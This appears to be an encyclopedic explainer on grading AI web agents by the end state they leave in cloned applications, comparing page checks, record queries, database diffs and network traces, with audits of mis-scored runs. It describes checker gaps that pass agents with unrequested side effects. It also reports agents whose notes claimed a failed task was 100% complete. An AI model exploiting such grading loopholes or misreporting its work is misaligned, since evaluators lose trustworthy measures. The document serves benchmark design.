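# End-state checking: grading AI agents by the state they leave in cloned web applications

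## What is end-state checking in a cloned application?

End-state checking is a method of grading AI agents that operate websites and business software. An agent works on a task inside a copy of an application, such as an online shop. When it stops, a program inspects the resulting pages and saved data and returns pass or fail. Researchers use these results to compare agents, and some training methods use them as rewards, so an error in the grading program can distort a ranking or reinforce bad behavior.

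An agent here is a language model run in a loop. A person states the task in ordinary language. A program called the harness shows the model the current web page, the model replies with an action, and the harness performs it in a browser and shows the model the new page. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit. In *WebArena* (2023), by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, the model can receive the page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page's links, buttons and text with a number for each element. The action `click [1582]` clicks the element with that number. Other actions type text, scroll, switch tabs or go to an address.

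### An invented example

Suppose a shop's customer tells the agent, "Cancel my pending order for the desk lamp." The shop's database holds the following.

| Record | Before the task | After a correct cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Order 101 (desk lamp) | shipped | shipped |
| Order 102 (desk lamp) | pending | cancelled |
| Order 103 (kettle) | pending | pending |
| Lamps in stock | 7 | 8 |
| Price of the lamp | 40 euros | 40 euros |
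| Refunds for order 102 | none | exactly one, of 40 euros |

Every other saved value stays the same. Order 101 is there to catch an agent that searches for "lamp" and acts on the first hit, and order 103 is there to catch one that looks only for the word "pending". The customer doesn't mention stock or refunds, but the shop's code changes both when an order moves to cancelled.

The middle column is the starting state, and the right-hand column is the end state, meaning the data and pages when the agent stops. A run is one attempt by an agent, from the starting state to its last action. The checker (also called a verifier, validator, evaluator or oracle) is the program that inspects the end state and returns the verdict. It may inspect page state, which is what the browser shows or holds, such as the address, text and form fields, or backend state, which is what the application has saved,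 usually rows in a database. The two can differ, for example when a page shows a cancellation that the server never saved.

The state diff is the list of database rows added, changed and removed between the start and end of a run. A correct run on the lamp task changes one order row and one product row and adds one refund row. The refund's id and timestamp are volatile fields, meaning they differ even between correct runs, so a sensible comparison skips them.

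### Why testers use clones

A clone is a self-hosted copy or imitation of a web application, filled with test data, that a tester can reset to a fixed starting state. Clones are built in two ways. Zhou and colleagues mostly took open-source software of the kind that real sites run on and loaded it with data sampled from those sites. Their code-hosting site, for example, is built on GitLab's code. Garg, Caples and colleagues instead wrote imitations of commercial sites for *REAL*, a benchmark presented in 2025. Their "Omnizon" has Amazon's look and shopping steps but runs on their own code.

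Researchers test agents on a clone mainly because the real shop keeps changing. Zhou and colleagues cite CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors), unpredictable edits to content and changes of configuration, any of which means that two agents tested a month apart have taken different tests. If the lamp's price rose to 45 euros between two runs, a checker that expected a refund of 40 would fail an agent that cancelled the order correctly.

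Agents on live sites can also make payments and other lasting changes, which Garg and colleagues note bring costs and safety problems. If an agent confuses order 103 with order 102 on a real site, a customer loses the kettle they ordered. Testers also can't make a live site run out of stock, slow down or throw an error to see how the agent responds. The REAL replicas can simulate delays and errors through settings in the URL.

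For grading, the main advantage of a clone is that the tester can query its data, such as the orders table, whereas on a live site the tester sees only what a customer sees. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists this access as one benefit of self-hosting the applications.

Tests are repeatable only if someone resets the application. Zhou and colleagues supply reset scripts, but Kerboua and colleagues object that WebArena and two benchmarks derived from it carry state over between tasks, so one agent's changes can affect a later test. In the lamp shop, if an earlier run has cancelled order 102, a checker that tests only that order's status will pass the next agent even if it does nothing. WebArena-Pro restores each application to its seeded data before every task.

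Cloned applications are less realistic than the sites they imitate. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic environments often lack the complexity of actual websites, which makes overfitting more likely. Kerboua and colleagues say that their applications reproduce the workflow of a familiar product without matching its data or features. A high score on clones is therefore weaker evidence of how well an agent would perform on the real sites.

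### The main test suites

*WebArena* (July 2023) has 812 tasks on a shop, a shop's administration site, a Reddit-like forum, GitLab and a map, along with a copy of English Wikipedia. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) uses ServiceNow, a platform on which companies run IT support, staff requests and similar office processes. Its tasks run on free developer instances of the real cloud product, so the researchers do not host the software. Its harder successor, *WorkArena++* (2024), still calls these instances "remote-hosted clones", and they serve the same purpose as clones because the checker can query their records.

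Two other suites have no web pages. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, June 2024) simulates the customer service desks of a shop and an airline. The agent calls software functions, and a second language model plays the customer. The shop agent's job includes cancelling pending orders, so the lamp task resembles real tasks in this suite. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, August 2024) simulates nine everyday apps with about 100 fictitious users and 750 tasks, which agents solve by writing code. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models, says the apps include abstract versions of Amazon, Spotify, Venmo and Gmail.

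REAL returned to browser-based testing in 2025 with 112 tasks on replicas of 11 popular websites. Its makers host all of them for anyone to use.

The November 2026 paper on WebArena-Pro, a current suite of this kind, describes 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, from file storage and team chat to accounting and flight search. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, share the best score of 62.3%. The WebArena-Pro abstract for the ICML conference earlier that year gave a best score of 37.0%. In 2023 the best agent on the original WebArena scored 14.4%, and human testers scored 78.2%. WebArena-Pro checks end states, but some of its criteria concern the actions an agent took along the way.

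Most suites produce tasks from templates, which are tasks with blanks that a program fills with different values, such as "Cancel my pending order for the {product}". WebArena has 812 tasks from 241 templates, and WorkArena has 19,912 instances from 33 templates. Templates save a lot of work, but a mistake in a template's checker can recur in every task made from it. Kerboua and colleagues used a separate template for each of their 300 tasks, for variety.

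For many tasks, the author also supplies a reference solution, a sequence of actions that completes the task correctly. Drouin and colleagues wrote theirs as scripts that drive the browser. The scripts prove that each task is possible, give learning agents something to imitate, and help the maintainers find tasks that a ServiceNow update has broken.

### Why grade the outcome

Comparing an agent's clicks with a reference solution can fail agents that complete the task by a different route. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for roughly this kind of comparison. In the lamp shop, one agent might open the account menu, then the order history, then order 102. Another might type the address of order 102 into the browser. A third might open order 101 by mistake, read "shipped", go back and open the right one. All three leave the same rows behind, and the customer has no reason to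 prefer one over another, but a click-by-click comparison would fail at least two of them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many web tasks have several legitimate routes, so success cannot mean reproducing a single one.

Outcome grading can also replace human graders, whose judgments are slow and noisy, but it shifts the labor to writing the tasks. Yao and colleagues write each task so that only one final database is correct, and they grade the agent by comparing its database with that one. If an instruction leaves out the preferred payment method, for example, several final databases could be legitimate. To find such gaps, they ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero. The lamp task has one correct end state only because a single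 lamp order is pending. If there were two, the agent would have to ask the customer which order to cancel before any end state could be correct.

End-state checking ignores the steps an agent took to reach the result. Dong (2026) argues in *OSWorld-Pro* that grading only the final product hides how and why agents fail, and splits more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to recover that information. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, against 83.4% on OSWorld, which grades by the final result. Dong's criticism is mainly that this grading makes failures hard to diagnose, and the pass-or-fail verdict may still be correct.

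Rules of conduct are harder to grade by end state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break a shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state, so checking the database won't catch the violation. But most tasks in these suites ask for a result, and for those it is natural to grade the result.

### What must change and what must not

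A correct end state satisfies two conditions. The postcondition is that the requested records exist with the requested values. In the lamp shop, order 102 must be cancelled, the stock must be 8, and a refund of 40 euros must exist for that order. The frame condition is that everything the task did not ask to alter stays the same. For example, orders 101 and 103 must keep their status, and the lamp must still cost 40 euros. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) also places extra copies of a requested record under the frame condition, so a second refund for order 102 violates it even though the postcondition required the first. A side effect is any change to saved data that the task did not ask for, including a duplicate.

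The term goes back to a problem in early AI research. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to prove in formal logic that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialing it. The proof failed because nothing in their premises established that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that as a hypothesis. They noted that with *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, one might have to write down *mn* such statements. A small shop with 20 operations and 500 saved values would need up to 10,000.

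One solution they proposed was to attach the facts to a "frame", state only which facts an action changes, and assume that the rest stay the same. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, addressed the problem in software engineering, where a specification has to cover both what a procedure does and what it leaves unchanged.

A tester cannot presume that the agent left everything else alone, because that is what the test has to check. But a tester with a clone has both the starting state and the end state, so they can compute the state diff and require it to contain the three expected rows and no others. Requiring that only order 102 change would fail every correct run, because the shop itself also restocks the lamp and issues the refund.

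A checker can pass a run whose outcome is wrong (a false positive) or fail a run whose outcome is right (a false negative). If the lamp checker tests only whether order 102 is cancelled, it passes an agent that cancels every pending order, including the one for the kettle. If it also requires the browser to finish on the page for order 102, it fails an agent that cancels the order and then goes back to the order list to make sure. Dong, Ma and colleagues keep a separate category for broken tasks, in which the instruction, the reference data or the environment makes success impossible, so a fail is not evidence about the agent.

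Tightening a check to catch bad runs can make it fail correct ones. Suppose the tester notices the cancelled kettle and now rejects any run that changes more than the three expected rows. If the shop logs each page visit in a separate table, every correct run will fail.

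## What does a checker read, and how does it decide?

An agent's run leaves evidence in the agent's final answer, the browser page, the database rows, and the requests the browser sent to the server. A checker compares some of this evidence with values that the task's author set in advance, so it can catch only the mistakes that appear in the evidence it reads. In the lamp task, for example, a correct run changes three rows, but the customer mentions only one of them. A checker that reads only that row would miss mistakes in the other two.

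### Page checks

WebArena uses different checks for different kinds of task. Drouin and colleagues count 812 tasks, of which 325 ask for information, 411 ask the agent to change content or settings, and 76 ask it to reach a particular page.

For an information task, the checker grades the text of the agent's answer in one of three ways. `exact_match` requires the same text as the reference answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. `must_include` passes any answer that contains the reference text. `fuzzy_match` uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, and passes only those judged "correct", not "partially correct". Zhou and colleagues compared 40 GPT-4 verdicts with their own judgment and agreed with 39. Of the 82 tasks that need GPT-4, 49 have a date or a duration as the answer, so GPT-4 only has to recognize the same value in another format.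 It made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of that kind. For the other 33 tasks, the only evidence of GPT-4's accuracy is the comparison of 40 verdicts.

An answer check ignores the site itself. An agent could find the right customer, delete a review along the way and still pass.

For the other tasks, the checker examines the site. An address match compares the final address in the browser with the expected one. For example, an agent passes the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" if it ends on the GitLab page that lists that user's merge requests. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of tedious web tasks, uses the same protocol.

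To match page content, the checker uses a locator to fetch the relevant content, then looks for required words in it. The locator can be a database query, a call to the site's own programming interface, or a line of JavaScript that picks one element out of a page, depending on what was practical for that site. One task asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York. The checker finds the address of the newest post, opens that page and extracts the post's text. It then tests whether the address contains "/f/nyc", the New York forum, and whether the text contains "a car in NYC". Because the checker loads the page itself, it reads what the server sends at grading time, not what the agent's screen showed.

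For the lamp task, a page-content match could look like this.

```
open shop/orders/102
text = contents of the status box on that page
pass if text contains "cancelled"
```

The correct run passes. The checker reads only one box on one page, so it does not cover the refund, the stock or the kettle order. Covering those requires a locator for each.

The locator also has to fetch the right amount of text. If this one took the whole page, a permanent notice such as "Shipped orders cannot be cancelled" would contain the required word, and an agent that did nothing would pass. But if a locator is very specific and an update to the shop renames the status box, it finds nothing and every correct run fails. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, a documentation page from the company whose platform WorkArena uses, cites this fragility as a reason to stop reading pages altogether.

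### Record queries

In WorkArena's form tasks, the agent must create a record, such as an incident report, by filling in between 1 and 26 fields. The checker queries the database for the entries the agent created and compares their values with the requested ones. For an order from the service catalog, it checks the items, the amounts and the specifications.

These two groups make up 14 of WorkArena's 33 templates, and the rest use other evidence. In the 12 list templates, the agent sorts or filters a table, and the checker inspects the resulting list in the browser. In two menu templates, the checker tests whether the agent has reached the right place or logged in as the right user. In the remaining five, the checker grades an answer. One of these accepts several forms of the same answer, such as "8.5/10", "85%" and "8.5 out of 10".

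A record query doesn't depend on what any page displays, but it covers only the fields included in it. A ServiceNow form has many other fields, and an agent might fill one in without being asked. To catch this, the form checker uses a script in the page, which Abrich calls the monitor. The monitor sets a flag when a field outside the task changes, and the checker gives a reward of 0 if it finds the flag. The verdict therefore depends on both backend state (the saved task fields) and page state (the flag).

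```
order = row 102 of the orders table
pass if order.status == "cancelled"
     and the page holds no "other field edited" flag
```

The correct run passes again. Misleading pages can't affect this version, but it reads only one row, so an agent that also cancelled the kettle order would pass too.

Comparing the entire state before and after a run would be difficult on ServiceNow. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which reviews benchmarks of this kind, notes that WorkArena's remote instances have no deterministic reset and no snapshots. Without a known starting state, the checker has no complete "before" to compare with the "after". Abrich suggests a smaller step, comparing the other fields of the saved record with their defaults.

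### Comparing the whole database

τ-bench does compare everything. The author of a task doesn't write out the final database by hand. They list the write actions that a correct agent would take, and these actions determine the goal database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on improving such benchmarks, calls the method final-state evaluation. It works because the functions that change τ-bench's data are deterministic, so the same writes from the same start produce the same rows.

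In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and will settle for whichever saves the most money if the agent can do only one. The reference solution contains a single write, the return of the water bottle. The agent's messages must also contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the savings that the customer asked about. Yao and colleagues write the reward as

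r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Both must be 1 for the agent to score. The agent may look up whatever it likes, in any order, because 8 of the 15 retail functions write nothing to the database.

```
goal = copy of the starting database
run cancel_order(102) on goal
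pass if end database == goal, ignoring refund ids and timestamps
```

The author specifies only the cancellation, and the shop's own code adds the refund and the restocked lamp to the goal, so the author doesn't have to remember them. The comparison also covers order 103, the price of the lamp and every other saved value, so it enforces the frame condition without a separate test for each value.

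This method has drawbacks, though. The author has to list every volatile field, and omitting one makes all correct runs fail. A bug in the clone can also go unnoticed. If the shop refunded 45 euros by mistake, both databases would contain the same wrong refund and the run would pass. The method also works only for tasks with a single correct end state.

*A Matter of TASTE* uses a single final check for simplicity and comparability, though it notes that this overlooks efficiency and interaction quality, among other things. Some newer benchmarks add other evidence. In the business-workflow benchmark from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), tasks specify expected changes, forbidden collateral changes and requirements for the dialogue. Two of the benchmark's five domains use rubrics as well as the database for grading.

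### Tests over the state diff

AppWorld runs a set of unit tests on the state diff, and each test asserts one fact. In one task, the agent must send Venmo payment requests to the coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner, and the reference solution sends three. According to Abrich, the tests check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing requests. They also match each new request to an expected share by its recipient.

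With tests like these, whoever writes them decides which details matter. They can leave out a free-text note, for example, whereas a whole-database comparison would fail a run that worded the note differently from the reference solution, unless someone had listed the note as volatile.

```
diff = rows added, changed and removed since the start
assert diff touches no tables except orders, products and refunds
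assert the only changed order is 102, and it is now "cancelled"
assert diff edits and removes no earlier refund
assert {refund.order: refund.amount for each new refund} == {102: 40}
```

The correct run passes all four assertions. The first fails any run that changes a table other than the three permitted ones, so an agent that altered the customer's address would fail. Within those three tables, the test catches errors only in the values it checks. No assertion here checks the product rows, so a run that left a wrong stock figure would still pass.

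The last line has a subtler gap because it builds a lookup table with one entry per order number. If the shop has issued two refunds for order 102, the second entry overwrites the first, and the result is the same `{102: 40}`. AppWorld's dinner task matches requests by receiver, and Abrich's audit found that this hides duplicate requests in the same way.

### Network traces

A network trace records the requests the browser sent to the server during a run, along with the responses. WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's revised release of WebArena, grades these traces and drops the page checks. ServiceNow presented it at a workshop in December 2025 and, according to *WebArena-Verified* (2026), released it as an installable package in January 2026.

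An agent must hand in two files. One is the trace, in the HTTP Archive format that web developers use for debugging. The other is a structured answer with named fields. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the project's quick-start guide, describes the main ones:

- `task_type`, which is RETRIEVE, MUTATE (change something) or NAVIGATE
- `status`, which is SUCCESS or a specific error, such as a missing item or a denied permission
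- `retrieved_data`, which holds the requested information, if any

The status codes replace a vaguer convention in the original WebArena, where an agent answered "N/A" if it thought a task was impossible. The task type catches an agent that misunderstands the request. If the task is to retrieve data and the agent only opens the page that contains it, the original checker could pass the run because the address is right. The new checker fails it because the agent reports NAVIGATE instead of RETRIEVE.

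WebArena-Verified also doesn't use the GPT-4 judge. In one example, the agent must report the number of successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The checker converts "Jan" to "january" and 12 to 12.0, applies the same conversions to the reference answer, and then requires an exact match. This takes little compute and produces the same result every time, but it only works because the agent has to use a fixed format.

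According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, each task has exactly one check on the structured answer and zero or more checks on the trace. A trace check can test a request's URL, the page it came from, its parameters or form data, and the status code of the response. The task's author can set it to ignore parameters that change between runs. In ServiceNow's example of a sales report, the check requires the dates February 1 to February 28, 2023, and ignores the session id and timestamp.

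```
pass if answer.task_type == "MUTATE" and answer.status == "SUCCESS"
     and the trace holds a POST to shop/orders/102/cancel
     with response status 200
```

POST is the usual method for submitting data, and 200 is the code for a request that succeeded. The correct run passes, and anyone with the two files can grade it again later without running the shop. If someone finds a mistake in a checker, they can correct old scores without paying for new runs. The result file includes checksums of the checker's code and of the task data, so two groups can confirm that they applied the same test. The agent still needs a working clone during the run. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a command-line interface for web agents, used this evaluator on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded.

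*WebArena Verified* (2025), by El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, states in its abstract that the benchmark verifies backend state for tasks that change something, and reports about 11% fewer false negatives for the one agent it evaluated. But ServiceNow's documentation for the benchmark describes a check on a trace of requests and response codes, which is weaker evidence than a saved row. Some applications return status 200 with a page that says "Something went wrong", and the documented event record has no field for the page's text. ServiceNow says that traces cannot show whether specific text appears on a page, what state the page's scripts hold, or what loads after the first display. A trace also leaves out what the server does internally, such as putting the lamp back in stock.

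### A program for actions and a model for answers

REAL checks tasks differently depending on their type. Its replica sites keep their data in the browser's local storage, which survives page reloads. When the agent goes to `/submit`, the site captures the final contents of that storage and the agent's answer. For a task that changes the site's data, a program finds the difference between the initial and final contents and tests it against a list of keys and values, all of which must match exactly. For a question, a language model judges the answer using a rubric written for that task. Some tasks need both checks, such as finding an item's price, buying the item and reporting the final cost.

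By this definition, a change that no assertion covers does not lower the reward. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* raises a different concern, that the retrieval tasks rely entirely on the model's judgment. REAL grades these answers with a rubric, which can accept ordinary prose, but the grader may itself be wrong. WebArena-Verified uses exact matching, which is predictable but requires the agent to learn a format that the customer never asked for.

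### Four faulty runs under five checkers

All five lamp checkers pass the correct run, but faulty runs can show how they differ. In the second row of the table, the agent sends the cancellation twice, and the shop refunds and restocks twice.

| Run | Page | Record | Whole database | Diff tests | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also cancels the kettle order | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
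| Sends the cancellation twice | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Server returns 200 but saves nothing | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Cancels correctly but reports failure | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

These verdicts depend on how the snippets are written. A page checker with more locators would catch the kettle order, and the diff tests would catch the second refund with one more assertion. Only the whole-database comparison catches all three errors in the saved data without extra work by the author. The last row is more debatable. The data are right, but the customer now believes the lamp is still on its way, so a fail seems fair if the report to the customer is part of the task. τ-bench and AppWorld can also test what the agent says, and a complete lamp checker probably should test that too.

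### When the page and the database disagree

A page is a copy of some of the application's data, made at a particular moment, and it can be wrong in either direction.

Suppose the shop's page shows "Order cancelled" as soon as the agent clicks and sends the request in the background, as many applications do to feel faster. If the agent's login has expired, the server rejects the request and order 102 stays pending, but the message may remain on the screen. A checker that reads the agent's screen would then pass the run, while one that loads a fresh copy of the order page or queries the database row would fail it.

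A checker can also make the opposite error, failing a correct run because it reads an old copy of a page. For example, if the agent cancels order 102 and then presses the back button, the browser shows the order list as it was a minute earlier, with the order still pending. This page can also mislead the agent, which may cancel the order a second time.

Evidence can also be lost before the checker reads it. WorkArena's monitor keeps its flag in a page variable, which normally disappears when the browser loads another page, and submitting the form loads a new page. The flag can therefore be gone even though the extra value is saved in the database. Abrich tested a repaired copy of the checker that stores the flag outside the page.

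A checker should generally read the place where the requested result has to persist. For a cancelled order, that is the orders table in the database. If the task is to sort a list by date, the result may exist only in the browser, and a database query would not find it. The distinction between browser and database is less clear in REAL, whose sites save their data in the browser.

### Checking once or after every step

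Most of these checkers run once. τ-bench grades when the simulated customer ends the conversation, REAL when the agent goes to `/submit`, and WebArena-Verified at any time after the run. If an agent cancels the kettle order by mistake and then reinstates it, a single check at the end may find nothing wrong. For many purposes that verdict is right, because the agent has still done the job, but it is wrong if the mistake had effects outside the database, such as an email telling the customer that the order was cancelled.

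The final check also has to wait until the application has finished processing the agent's actions. If the shop issues refunds through a background job that takes ten seconds, a checker that runs after two seconds will find no refund and fail a correct run.

BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, calls the task's checker after every step, once the step's actions have run and the page has loaded. The checker returns a reward, an optional message for the agent, and a "done" flag that ends the run, so it can affect the run as well as grade it. According to Drouin and colleagues, its feedback can point out problems such as an unfilled mandatory field, which an agent in a real office might have to notice alone. The checker can also end the run early. If the lamp checker returned success as soon as order 102 was cancelled, an agent that was about to cancel the kettle order as well would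 pass, because the run would end first. Similarly, the run may end before an agent that fills in a forbidden field can clear it.

A checker that runs at every step can still miss changes, as WorkArena's monitor shows. The monitor reacts to an event that the browser issues when a field changes. For a drop-down menu, this happens as soon as the agent picks an option, but for a text field it happens only when the cursor leaves the field. If an agent types into an extra text field and then completes the rest of the form, the monitor's flag appears when the agent moves to the next field, and the next check ends the run with a reward of 0. If the agent fills the extra field last, the flag cannot appear until it clicks Submit, and the page load that follows can erase the flag before the check runs. Abrich suggests this is probably why the order of filling changed the verdict in his tests.

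The same sequence of actions can also receive different verdicts depending on how it is grouped into steps. A BrowserGym step may contain several actions, so an agent that fills a field and submits the form in one step gets a single check, after the new page has loaded. AgentLab, the companion library for building agents, has settings for GPT-4o and Claude that allow only one action per step, so each action gets its own check.

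Some designs fall between the two extremes. REAL lets a researcher see the state difference at any moment by opening `/finish`, and it logs the completion of subtasks separately in 63 of its 112 tasks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a comparison of several benchmarks, describes ToolSandbox, which checks intermediate and final milestones as well as forbidden events. A check for forbidden events would catch an agent that cancels the kettle order and then restores it.

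A network trace allows something similar even though the checker runs only once, because the trace preserves the order of events. ServiceNow's trace checker has a setting that either requires the most recent event to match or accepts a match anywhere in the trace. Both options can misgrade the lamp task. Requiring the last page load to match fails an agent that returns to the order list to check that the order was cancelled, while accepting any match passes an agent that cancels the order and then reinstates it.

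## How often do end-state checks reject work that was done correctly?

Strict checkers sometimes fail agents that have done what the customer wanted. Researchers measure how often this happens by having people regrade recorded runs and comparing their verdicts with the checker's. The error rates range from about a tenth to almost a half, partly because the studies use different denominators.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, regraded runs on a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. In their best setting, the checker passed 51 runs and failed 114. Reviewers found that 12 of the failed runs had completed the task, which brings the successes to 63. The checker therefore denied the agent credit for 19% of its correct work (12 of 63). The share of fails that were wrong, 10.5% (12 of 114), is more useful for judging whether to believe a single fail.

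### Regrading recorded failures

Dong and colleagues measured the first kind of error. They sampled 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, independently read each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots and labeled the run a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labeled 104 runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46 runs, the models' shared verdict stood.

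Of the 150 failing grades, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. False negatives made up 10.7% of the 150, and broken tasks made up 4.7%.

| Benchmark | Fails audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
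| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

AssistantBench's broken tasks came from dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, problems that clones avoid. WebArena's five false negatives were all correct answers that its string matching rejected. In one, the agent looked at the top ten posts of a books forum and correctly listed the five that recommended a single book.

WorkArena's checks wrongly failed none of 24 runs, which is encouraging for record checks, but the sample is small. The interval formula that Dong and colleagues used for the overall rate gives roughly 0% to 14% for WorkArena and 10% to 42% for WebArena's 5 in 23. Reading saved state can't be the whole explanation for WorkArena's result, since OSWorld's checkers also read saved state and wrongly failed eight runs. A more likely reason is that WorkArena's form tasks specify the value of each field, which leaves little room for a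 second correct result.

The labels are also uncertain. Of the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude judged the checker's verdict wrong on 7.7%, GPT-5.5 on 13.5%, and the two human groups on 13.5% and 20.2%. This set contains every run on which the models disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An audit based only on text logs may therefore make a checker look more accurate than it is.

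Because Dong and colleagues sampled only fails, their audit can't show how often these checkers pass bad runs.

### Regrading passes as well as fails

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) covered both kinds of verdict in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 runs by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the four web benchmarks in the table above and on WorkArena++. Six experts answered three questions about each run: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself.

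When the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (precision). The checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful (recall) and rejected the other 44%.

Recall was 53.8% on WebArena, 91.9% on WorkArena and 38.5% on the harder WorkArena++. The first two figures fit the pattern in Dong and colleagues' audit, but the two studies aren't independent because Dong and colleagues took their web runs from this collection. The WorkArena++ figure may rest on very few successes (5 out of 13 would produce it), but it is a reason to doubt that reading records is enough to make a check reliable.

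The 44% is probably too high because *AgentRewardBench* treats its experts' labels as correct. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a new reviewer rechecked 30 randomly sampled runs those experts had labeled successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the task asked for the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a mattress listing with a mobile screenshot.

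The checkers passed 56 of every 100 labeled successes and rejected 44. If this rate of mislabeling held for all the successes, and the checkers rejected every mislabeled run, 27 of the 44 rejections would have been right. The other 17 would be wrong rejections among 73 real successes, or about 24%. This is the most favorable case for the checkers, and it is based on one reviewer and 30 runs. The true figure for these benchmarks is plausibly between 24% and 44%.

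Gan and colleagues had stricter rules for overturning a verdict, and their runs come from a newer model, GPT-5.5. Reviewers changed a fail to a success only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They trusted the state of the site first, then screenshots, then the result of each action, then the final answer. The agent's own notes could never override the state of the site. This was sensible because in seven of the 102 genuine failures in the best setting, the agent had written in its notes that the task was 100% complete.

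Across four settings, the reviewers found 47 correct runs that the checker had rejected. The checker had rejected 15.5% to 24.6% of the correct runs, depending on the setting, which lowered the reported scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. As in Dong and colleagues' audit, nobody rechecked the runs that passed, so the totals still include any that passed wrongly.

An error of this size would matter less if it affected every agent equally. One agent in the audit passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 43 with a limit of 25, so it appeared to do worse with more steps. But the checker had rejected 9 correct runs at the shorter limit and 14 at the longer one, and the corrected totals were 58 and 57. The six-task gap could also have been noise, since Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and they warn against comparing the two limits directly. Still, a developer who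 trusted the raw scores might have lowered the step limit for no good reason.

### What WebArena-Verified changed

WebArena's own checkers cause many of these errors, which ServiceNow tried to fix in a revised version. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks, in which the team repaired checks that did not match their tasks and rewrote ambiguous instructions. They also replaced substring matching with type-specific comparisons, so that dates are compared as dates and amounts of money as amounts.

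False negatives fell by about 11% on the team's one baseline agent, but the drop is hard to interpret because the abstract gives no starting rate. If the 11% is relative, an agent with 47 false negatives would still have about 42 after the revision. If it means 11 percentage points, the revision removed a large share of the false negatives. Either way, one agent is weak evidence about the benchmark, because different agents phrase answers differently and trigger different checker faults.

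The release also includes a "Hard" subset of 258 tasks for cheaper testing. According to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, the team estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents, then limited how many tasks could come from each category. They left out tasks that use only the map site because of contamination. Choosing tasks by difficulty makes the quality of the checkers more important, because a task whose checker rejects every correct run looks extremely hard and is likely to be included.

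The audit missed some problems. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which presents an agent called Baya, examined 623 single-site tasks using the revised instructions and labeled 42 of them (6.7%) as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, even for a fully capable agent. It also corrected some of the reference data by hand.

### Why correct work fails

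An end-state check can reject correct work because of how the answer is formatted. Suppose the customer asks the agent to cancel the lamp order and report its new status. The shop's page shows "Canceled" and the agent repeats the word, but the task's author wrote "Cancelled" as the reference answer, so an exact match fails the run.

Many checkers normalize both texts before comparing them. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, removes differences in capital letters, accents, spacing, quotation marks and Markdown formatting, and it treats "thirteen" and "13" as the same number. This would not help with "Canceled", because the two spellings still differ after normalization. The check would have to list both spellings or compare the status code in the database.

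Gan and colleagues also overturned failing grades where the agent had added harmless extra text or listed items in a different order when the task didn't specify one. These grading mistakes are easy to fix once someone notices them, but the check's author has to anticipate each variation or find it in a failed run.

A task can have several valid end states. The shop's cancellation form has an optional box for a note. One agent leaves it empty, and another writes "No longer needed". Both cancel order 102, with the same refund and restocking. If the reference solution left the box empty, a whole-database comparison fails the second agent.

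I think most customers would accept either result, although someone could object that the second agent invented a reason that the customer never gave.

 That disagreement is about the frame condition, and the author has to settle it before anyone can say whether the fail was wrong.

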